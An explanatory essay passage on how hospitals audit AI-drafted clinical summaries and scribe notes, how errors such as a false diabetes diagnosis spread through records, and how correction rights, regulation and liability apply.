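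The pilot provides useful evidence that physicians wanted the drafts and noticed no disasters. It does not show what share of the errors physicians caught, because it has no independent count of errors in the drafts or in the summaries they signed. A hospital could measure that share by having someone outside the ward audit a random sample of the same discharges.

### Auditing a sample

The University of California, Davis, used a helpful sampling method to audit an AI scribe, although its clinicians compared each draft with a consultation they remembered rather than a patient's whole record. Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians to assess ten drafts on each of two days during the pilot in July and August 2024. Ten drafts were meant to cover most of a day's patients, so physicians had less opportunity to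 select unusual notes. Entering the answers took a median of 38 seconds per note.

The physicians assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes (4.7%). They found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed something that someone did say. The physicians also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected, and 19 notes (5.3%) had an error scored 4 or 5. One draft wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin. Another confused a medicine stopped years ago with one stopped the day before, an error scored 3 that would also make a timeline wrong.

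If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would have contained a serious error. This estimate is rough because the physicians were volunteers, most assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested, and they judged drafts of their own consultations.

An audit of record summaries takes longer because the auditor must read the notes behind each summary. This is practical for one hospital stay, since Grolleau and colleagues' patients had a median of 12 progress notes. For a record that covers decades, the auditor could check only current medicines, allergies, major diagnoses and their dates. Like a clinician checking a summary, she should list what it needs to include before she sees the draft. She also needs every document the software had, and a second auditor should repeat part of the work.

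To measure how well the check works, the hospital must keep each draft as the software wrote it. An auditor finds the errors in the draft and then sees which are gone from the signed version.

Suppose an audit of 100 summaries gives these invented results.

| | Errors in the drafts | Left after review | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| False or altered statements | 20 | 6 | 70% |
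| Wrong dates | 10 | 7 | 30% |
| All | 80 | 48 | 40% |

The overall rate of 40% doesn't show that these clinicians catch most false statements but miss most omissions. This hospital would gain more from software that looks for omissions than from another reminder to watch for hallucinations. The auditor should separately count any errors the clinician introduced.

Software can examine many more summaries than people can. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) analysed a 10% sample of sessions on Stanford's ChatEHR from September to December 2025, using a method adapted from VeriFact. They estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Like VeriFact, the method can't find omissions. It also can't show which errors users noticed, because it examines only what the model wrote. Automatic error flags can also be wrong,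 so Duke has a person confirm a finding before anyone reports it as fact.

### Ratings, edits and time saved

Many hospitals already collect figures that look like evidence of checking. These figures are easy to collect and have some uses, but none of them measures the share of errors that clinicians catch.

Users rarely click thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied 74,729 interactions with a model built into an academic medical centre's record software. Users had rated 1,196 of them, or 1.6%. Residents used the tool often but seldom gave ratings, while nurses gave them much more readily, so the ratings do not represent users as a whole. Voluntary feedback also became less frequent at the Brussels hospital after its assistant moved from a pilot into routine use.

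The answers are hard to interpret as well. A user may reject a correct summary because of its style, or give a thumbs-up to one with an error they missed. In the UC San Diego study, physicians gave positive ratings to some summaries whose faults they had described in writing.

Ratings may still help an auditor decide which answers to check. Unell and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a user would reject an answer, based on the user's question, profession and department and the model in use. Given one rejected answer and one accepted answer, the program assigned the rejected one a higher risk of rejection about 72% of the time. But it predicts dissatisfaction, so an auditor who followed it would miss errors in answers that users like.

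Edit rates have a similar problem. In supplier data from UC Davis, physicians had changed at least one word in 85% of 960 notes. Yet they reported a problem in only 32% of the notes they assessed. The two groups of notes differ, but the gap suggests that many edits had nothing to do with errors. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The first may miss errors or get good drafts, and the second may be careful or dislike the software's style. In the NYU Langone study by Small and colleagues, the more lightly edited accounts were left with more false statements.

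Physicians at UC Davis left 14.9% of notes unedited. A correct note needs no edits, so this doesn't prove that anyone skipped the check. Taylor and colleagues sensibly suggest tracking this share over time. If it doubles in six months while the software stays the same, clinicians may be paying less attention, and the hospital should audit more notes to find out.

Time saved is even less informative, because a physician can save time by checking less. It is also easy to misjudge. More than 65% of Stanford's physicians thought MedAgentBrief saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved them over 15 minutes per summary. According to the record software's logs, five of the seven physicians with earlier data saved up to 2.9 minutes, while the other two took up to 1.5 minutes longer.

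Errors that clinicians correct before signing often go uncounted. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* reports on a British pilot of an AI scribe in 55 practices. According to an unnamed audience member at a Birmingham conference, panellists said the scribe got things wrong about one time in ten. The article found no public breakdown of those errors by type or risk. When a doctor fixes a wrong dose on the screen, the patient is safe, but the hospital doesn't learn that the software made the error.

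Signed summaries alone don't show how many errors clinicians caught. If a hospital finds ten errors in them, the software may have made 100 errors and clinicians caught 90, or it may have made ten and clinicians caught none. Those situations call for different remedies. The article proposes a button for reporting an error with one tap, but saved drafts are more reliable because they don't depend on a busy doctor remembering to press it.

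### Planting errors

An audit of saved drafts can measure the catch rate only for errors that the software made and the auditors found. Serious errors may be too rare to measure this way. If one summary in 100 has a serious error, an audit of 100 summaries has a 37% chance of containing none. If the hospital plants errors instead, it knows exactly what there is to find.

The exercise should use a training copy of the record system, so that no false information can affect a patient's care. Staff take drafts that auditors have already checked and alter some of them. The alterations should match the software's usual mistakes, such as a stopped medicine listed as current, a missing biopsy result, or an old stroke dated to the latest admission. Clinicians then review all the drafts in the time they would normally have. The unaltered drafts show how often reviewers change something that was right.

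The hospitals described here have not reported running such exercises routinely, so this design draws on research such as Biro and colleagues' experiment with patient messages. Clinicians who know they are taking part may look harder than usual, and the result would then overstate how well the everyday check works.

The result also needs a margin of error. If clinicians catch 10 of 20 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 73%. If the true rate were 27%, clinicians would catch 10 or more of the 20 in only about one exercise in 40, and if it were 73%, they would catch 10 or fewer about as rarely.

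| Errors caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15–95% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 27–73% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |

A manager whose clinicians caught 10 of 20 planted errors therefore can't tell whether they generally catch most errors or miss most of them. Dividing the 20 errors among four types leaves five of each, too few for a useful estimate of the catch rate for any type. A hospital would need about 100 planted errors in each of two rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%.

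Several clinicians can review the same drafts. In Biro and colleagues' study, 20 physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts, giving 80 chances to catch an error. But those results depend heavily on how hard the four errors were to spot. Similarly, a test in which two doctors review 100 planted errors mainly measures how well those two doctors check. The intervals in the table assume independent results, so the real uncertainty in either case is larger.

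### Testing again after a change

An AI tool that tests well may do worse after its model is replaced or its prompt is reworded. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same 823 cases. Hyperscribe turns recorded consultations into entries in the record, and several of the researchers work for its maker, Canvas Medical. Twenty clinicians wrote the marking criteria, and their part of the project took 919 hours. After that, testing a version cost about $3,600.

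The first four versions, which differed in their prompts and structure, all had median scores of 83–84%. When the company switched to newer models, the median rose to about 95%. The same test would also have revealed a decline. Hospitals should look at the worst results as well as the median. In one early version, the median barely changed from the start (84.0% to 83.6%), but the 25th percentile fell from 54% to 50%.

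Stanford keeps a set of test cases with clinician-approved answers for each fixed task that ChatEHR performs, such as a pre-visit summary. Staff rerun the cases whenever a supplier updates or retires the model. They also extract some of the test patients' data again from time to time, which can reveal that some notes no longer reach the model, even if the model hasn't changed.

A fault in the software around the model can matter as much as a fault in the model itself. In May 2026, Duke found that the part of Scout that searches the record could fail partway through a task, and the model might then write an answer without supporting evidence. Duke moved the check for evidence to just before the model writes its answer and added two tests that run before every new release.

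These tests cover only the software. Trust in a better model can make reviewers less careful, so a major update also calls for another audit of signed summaries or another round of planted errors. A hospital that switches products has to start again. At Stanford, a tool from the hospital's record supplier was due to replace MedAgentBrief. The pilot results do not apply to that tool, and the researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate suppliers' tools.

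If a test reveals a fault, the hospital has to find out who has already received a faulty summary. Scout logs the user, the patient, the answer and its sources each time someone uses a saved instruction, so Duke can trace the people affected. Without such logs, a hospital can fix the software but won't know which signed summaries to correct.

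## When an error enters the record: spread, correction and responsibility

A reviewer can notice an error and still file it, as seems to have happened at a London patient's GP practice. Staff there used Annie, a tool from the UK company Anima Health, to summarise incoming documents. Nolan (2025) reconstructed the case for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, using the patient's account and his medical records.

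### The Annie case

The patient was a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie produced a summary around that time that omitted the tonsillitis and falsely listed chest pain and shortness of breath, which it attributed to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". The records also wrongly showed type 2 diabetes, diagnosed late the previous year, and several medicines with doses. The source document had supposedly come from "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City". That address looks like placeholder text, so the model may have been imitating a sample letter rather than summarising a real one, but nobody has confirmed this.

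A staff member whose job was to summarise documents spotted the mistake and began to correct it. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, this person then got distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version".

The man later received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He assumed it was an administrative error. The next day he had a routine blood test, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They looked through his history and found AI-generated summaries. He then asked for his full record and found the entry that had added the diabetes diagnosis, labelled "generated by Annie AI". Nolan presumes that this entry led to the invitation.

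Noble called it a "one-off case of human error". He said the practice used AI in a limited, supervised way, and that the tool only suggested codes and a summary, which a person had to review before filing. Anima Health did not respond to Fortune's questions, so the article's only defence of the tool comes from Noble.

His account is plausible, and the check partly worked, since somebody noticed the error. But his account doesn't explain why the tool wrote such a summary, or why the software would still accept the original after someone had started correcting it. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

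Better design could have prevented this slip. The software could block the filing of a draft while a corrected version is open, or show the reviewer exactly which text is about to enter the record. It could also compare the sender's address with a list of real hospitals. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, expects manufacturers to reduce risk through design or other protective measures before they resort to warnings. The guidance is about voice software and came out a year after the case, so Anima didn't break it, but the same reasoning applies to the way software saves a summary.

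### Errors that patients find

A nurse and the patient himself found the false diabetes diagnosis. In the summer of 2026, Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, warned that other patients were also finding errors that clinicians had missed, though its warning was about AI scribes rather than summaries of records.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes some of the cases, which became news at the end of August. One scribe dropped the word "null" from a patient's test result of "null demyelination", which meant no sign of the nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. Another replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

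These cases show that errors get past clinicians, but not how often. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories from people who chose to send them in. People with a bad experience had more reason to write, although one patient said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes. Mistakes in records are not new. Pharmacy Business reported that 23% of 1,800 adults surveyed in England in March 2025 had noticed something wrong or missing in their records.

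Patients are well placed to check a scribe's note because they were at the consultation. When a summary covers a whole record, they can confirm the major facts, such as whether they have diabetes, but are less likely to know a blood result from 2019. Some patients can't check at all. One person who wrote to Healthwatch England has a communication disability and disagreed with the AI-generated notes of an appointment. The NHS worker who spoke to Nolan said that many elderly or less literate patients might never realise there was a problem.

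In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output. Healthwatch England wants regulators to agree on what staff must do to check a summary, and how.

### How a false entry spreads

If a doctor reads a faulty summary before a visit and closes it, the error doesn't spread unless she acts on it. Once someone files the summary, other people and software treat it as part of the patient's history.

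Copying is the oldest way for an error to spread through a record. About half the words in the hospital notes that Steinkamp and colleagues studied were duplicates, so a false diagnosis of type 2 diabetes could easily pass from one note to the next. After five doctors have pasted it into their own notes, a reader sees six notes that appear to agree, although all six depend on one mistake.

A coded error can spread without anyone reading it. GP software stores diagnoses as codes so that a practice can search for everyone with a particular condition. A search for the diabetes code produces a list of people to invite for eye screening. Annie suggested codes as well as a summary, so a false code may well have led to the London patient's invitation. The same code would also raise his score on a heart disease risk calculator that includes diabetes.

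Two faults that didn't involve language models show how many patients a coding error can affect. In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi mention that an error in how one GP system matched codes to QRisk2, a heart risk calculator, affected up to 270,000 people. Wrong codes can also stop patients from being invited for a vaccination. Digital Health's *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* describes wrong vaccination codes linked to software from Accurx, mainly for a vaccine against a respiratory virus. There was no evidence of harm, but practices, which had an average of under 200 cases each, had to search their records for people who were due a vaccination and hadn't received one.

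### AI summaries that read earlier AI summaries

A summariser reads whatever is in the record, including text that another model wrote. In November 2026, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested the effect of this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They added AI-written text to the records of 300 hospital stays from a public collection of American records that predates language models. Seven models then wrote hospital courses from the altered records.

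In the first experiment, the researchers inserted AI summaries of the preceding notes, making up 5% to 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of copied human text or standard filler text in the same places. The main model they tested was Gemma 4 26B. When half the record was inserted text, an LLM judge rated the model's hospital courses 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a 1-to-5 scale if that text was AI summaries rather than copied human text.

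That drop is small, about half the variation between runs, but it was consistent. When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, all seven models produced hospital courses whose wording was slightly further from the clinician's own account.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of the AI summaries makes the difference. Their style doesn't seem to be the cause, since the later hospital courses were no worse when a model reworded copied notes without changing their content. This may be because the first model's choice of facts influences the second's, but the experiment didn't test that.

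The second experiment is closer to the Annie case. The researchers chose a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the patient's record and had a model add it to a note as an unconfirmed possibility. The comparison record contained the same AI-reworded passage without the diagnosis. They then calculated:

propagation rate = stays where only the summary of the altered record mentions the diagnosis ÷ all stays tested

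| Model that wrote the later summary | Diagnosis related to the main illness | Unrelated diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B, with a different model writing the false diagnosis | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Five other models | 5.8–31.2% | 2.5–23.9% |

The lower rates in the second row seem to be due to shorter insertions, because insertions of similar length spread at similar rates. The later summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. Overall quality scores didn't detectably change, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would not notice false diagnoses spreading.

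A patient with a long illness may have many summaries. If each summary has a 24.6% chance of repeating the false diagnosis, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of five later summaries repeats it is 76% (1 − 0.754⁵). The chance is only about 25% if summaries of some patients' records always repeat the diagnosis and summaries of the rest never do. The true figure is probably between the two.

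A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries. He considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses unsupported, which suggests the automatic method of choosing them was imperfect. Seven of those 14 reached the later summary, and he judged five of the seven likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

The AI text in this study was artificial, and the researchers added it in a single round, whereas real AI notes accumulate over years. They used models they could run on their own computers rather than the strongest commercial ones. They also planted only tentative diagnoses. A firm statement such as "type 2 diabetes" might spread more often, because an established disease is more relevant to a summary.

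### Correcting a filed error

Staff should correct an entry without erasing the original. They mark it as wrong, add the correct information, and record who made the change, when and why. The software keeps the earlier version in an audit trail, a log of every change. If staff deleted the London patient's false diabetes diagnosis without a trace, nobody could later explain why he had been invited to screening or find out whether a doctor had acted on it.

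Correcting the original entry is not enough if the error has already spread. The table applies this to a false diagnosis of diabetes.

| Where the diagnosis may be | What it can do there | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The summary itself | Mislead the next reader | Mark it as wrong and add the correct history |
| The coded list of conditions | Trigger invitations and alter risk scores | Mark the code as an error |
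| The screening service's list | Produce another invitation next year | Tell the service |
| Letters and referrals sent since | Put the error in another organisation's record | Send a correction to each recipient |
| Later notes that repeat it | Make it look well supported | Search for it and correct each note |
| Other AI summaries | Present it as established history | Produce new ones after the correction |

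After a correction, someone should run the summariser again and check the new summary. If the summariser can still read the old version, it may repeat the diagnosis. Even a clear correction such as "diabetes entered in error" is a risk, because a model could restore the mistake by dropping the last three words, much as the scribe dropped "null".

Patients in the US, the UK and the EU have a legal right to ask for a correction to their records. In the US, this right comes from the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). In the EU, it comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept a version of that law after leaving the EU.

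| | US | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a response | 60 days, with one possible extension of 30 days | One month, with up to two more for complex requests |
| How the correction works | The provider identifies the affected records and attaches or links the amendment | The organisation corrects inaccurate data and completes incomplete data |
| Who else must hear of it | People the patient names, and others who may rely on the error to the patient's harm | Everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
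| If the provider refuses | The patient can have a statement of disagreement attached | The patient can complain to the data protection regulator or go to court |

Under HIPAA, a provider can refuse a request to amend an entry if the entry is accurate and complete, or if another organisation created it and can still amend it. A patient whose record contains a false diagnosis from another hospital's letter may therefore have to ask that hospital first. UK and EU laws let patients ask an organisation to restrict its use of disputed data while it checks the data's accuracy.

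Providers often resist removing a diagnosis that later turned out to be wrong, because the record correctly shows what a doctor believed at the time. This is a good argument for keeping a doctor's mistaken opinion on file, but a much weaker one for keeping a hallucination, because no doctor ever held that opinion. A hallucinated entry should stay in the audit trail but not in the patient's history.

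All of these rights depend on somebody noticing the error, which is especially hard for a patient when the error is an omission.

### The rules in December 2026

In the US and Britain, software that only summarises records for a clinician to review can usually avoid regulation as a medical device. When it does, no regulator tests its accuracy before it goes on sale.

American law has excluded some kinds of health software from the definition of a device since 2016. The current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January. The FDA lists four conditions that software supporting clinical decisions must meet to be excluded:

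- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings
- it displays or analyses medical information, which can include discharge summaries
- it supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to her
- it lets her review the basis of a recommendation herself, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software

JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a legal commentary, lists software that summarises patient data among the functions that may not be classed as medical devices. Software for time-critical decisions is still classed as a device.

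The fourth condition fits summaries poorly because a source link lets a doctor review the basis of a sentence but not of an omission. In 2024, EHRIntelligence reported a warning from Katherine Goodman of the University of Maryland that models which summarise records could harm patients and would probably escape FDA oversight. The agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, but the paper proposes no change in policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

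In Britain, the MHRA's guidance of 29 July 2026 covers voice products, some of which also read the patient's record. One example is a product that drafts a discharge summary from the record for a clinician to review and edit. The MHRA says this product is not a medical device. It would become one if it suggested diagnoses, or if the manufacturer advertised that it guided treatment. The guidance does not cover a timeline tool with no voice function, but the same legal definition of a medical device applies to it.

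The MHRA gives five examples of products that are not medical devices, and in each it assumes that a clinician will review the output. Such software therefore avoids device regulation partly because clinicians are expected to check it, but the evidence so far suggests that they miss many errors.

The Royal College of Physicians criticised the decision, fearing that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts, and that similar products will face different rules depending on how companies market them. The NHS had previously been stricter about voice products. In a June statement, Anima (2025) quotes an NHS requirement that any voice product that summarises must be registered as at least a Class I device, the lowest-risk class.

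But registration in Class I would not have guaranteed accuracy, and Annie was in that class. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up, found that many companies place their own AI products in Class I. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission believes this leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood.

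NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) sets expectations for English hospitals whether or not a product is a medical device. Users remain responsible for checking the output. Boards should make sure that staff are trained and know how to report incidents, and that the hospital has considered automation bias. Contracts should let the hospital monitor the product's performance, including when the supplier updates the model.

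The EU's AI Act sets a more specific duty of human oversight for high-risk systems. Manufacturers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For AI in medical devices that need outside certification, the Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. Either way, the duty does not yet apply to those devices in December 2026. It may never apply to a tool that only summarises records, because such a tool may not count as a medical device, and summarising records is not on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

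### Enforcement over accuracy claims

State authorities can act against companies over the claims they make about a summariser. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital stays. The company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 (the same rate), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

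Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports that at least four Texas hospitals had Pieces' software, and that the company agreed to define its accuracy measures clearly in its advertising. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that its published rate was accurate. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general's office can end it on request after one year.

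A severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 is very difficult to demonstrate. By the 3/*n* rule for tests that find no errors, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. A hospital that sees such a figure should ask how many summaries people checked and what they counted as severe.

### Who answers for a missed error

In England, a patient harmed by a faulty summary would normally claim against the NHS organisation that treated them. NHS Resolution considers this far more likely than a claim against the software's developer. Its schemes cover negligence claims involving AI, even if an employee used a tool the hospital hadn't approved, but they don't pay for defending criminal charges of gross negligence.

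According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an NHS trust has a duty of care under existing law that it can't delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the software was defective. It is also liable for employees who use AI negligently. The trust may be able to recover money from a supplier whose product caused the harm, especially if the contract provides for it.

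Under the Bolam test, as refined in the later case of Bolitho, whether the clinician was negligent depends on whether a responsible body of professional opinion would accept what they did, as long as that opinion stands up to logical analysis. A court would hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done in the same situation. For a timeline, the experts would have to say how much of a long record a doctor should open in a ten-minute appointment, and existing guidance gives them little help. NHS guidance quoted by Pulse Today describes liability for AI products as "complex and largely uncharted".

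The patient also has to prove that the negligence caused harm. The man in the Annie case spent an evening worrying and received an unnecessary invitation, which would give him little to claim for. He would have more to claim for if a doctor had prescribed him diabetes drugs and his blood sugar had fallen dangerously low.

If a clinician makes a reasonable check and still misses the error, Clyde & Co expect her to argue, if sued, that she was not negligent, so the patient may have to seek compensation from the software company instead. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is hard to apply to software that isn't part of a physical product, and the Law Commission is to review the Act's definition of a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

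Doctors have a professional duty to keep accurate records. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, advises that this duty extends to notes written by transcription software. A doctor could therefore face questions from her professional regulator about an error in those notes, even when her employer's insurer pays the compensation claim.

There are good reasons to hold the signing clinician responsible. She is usually the last person who can compare the draft with the record before the draft is filed, and she can refuse to sign it. Doctors already sign letters that others typed and summaries that trainees drafted. She would also have less reason to check the draft if she could blame the software for anything she missed.

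The case against holding the clinician responsible is that she controls very little of what determines whether she will catch an error. Her employer chooses the software and decides how much time she has, and the supplier decides what the model reads and what appears on the screen. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) argues that doctors could be held wholly liable for following a wrong AI suggestion, because product liability law was not designed with AI in mind. Medical Protection has an interest in limiting doctors' liability, but the National Commission shares some of its concern. The Commission recommends contracts that spell out the duties of supplier and buyer, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) announced the recommendations,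 which are not law, on 10 September and said a formal government response would follow.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a doctor's signature means. It is fair to expect her to make a reasonable check, which is all that negligence law requires, but not to guarantee that a summary of several hundred notes is complete. If a hospital allows five minutes for a check that takes thirty, it has accepted the risk and should take responsibility for it.

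The law firm Clyde & Co recommends that doctors who use AI chatbots document why they used the tool, what they typed, how they applied the answer and why they agreed with it. This is sensible for a difficult diagnosis, but doing it for every chart summary could take more time than the summary saves. A hospital can record much of this information automatically by keeping the draft, the software version and a list of the sources the clinician opened.

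Blaming the person who signed also does little to prevent the next error. The staff member in the Annie case made a mistake that more care might have avoided. But a more careful colleague would still be using software that could file the wrong version, and only the supplier could change that.
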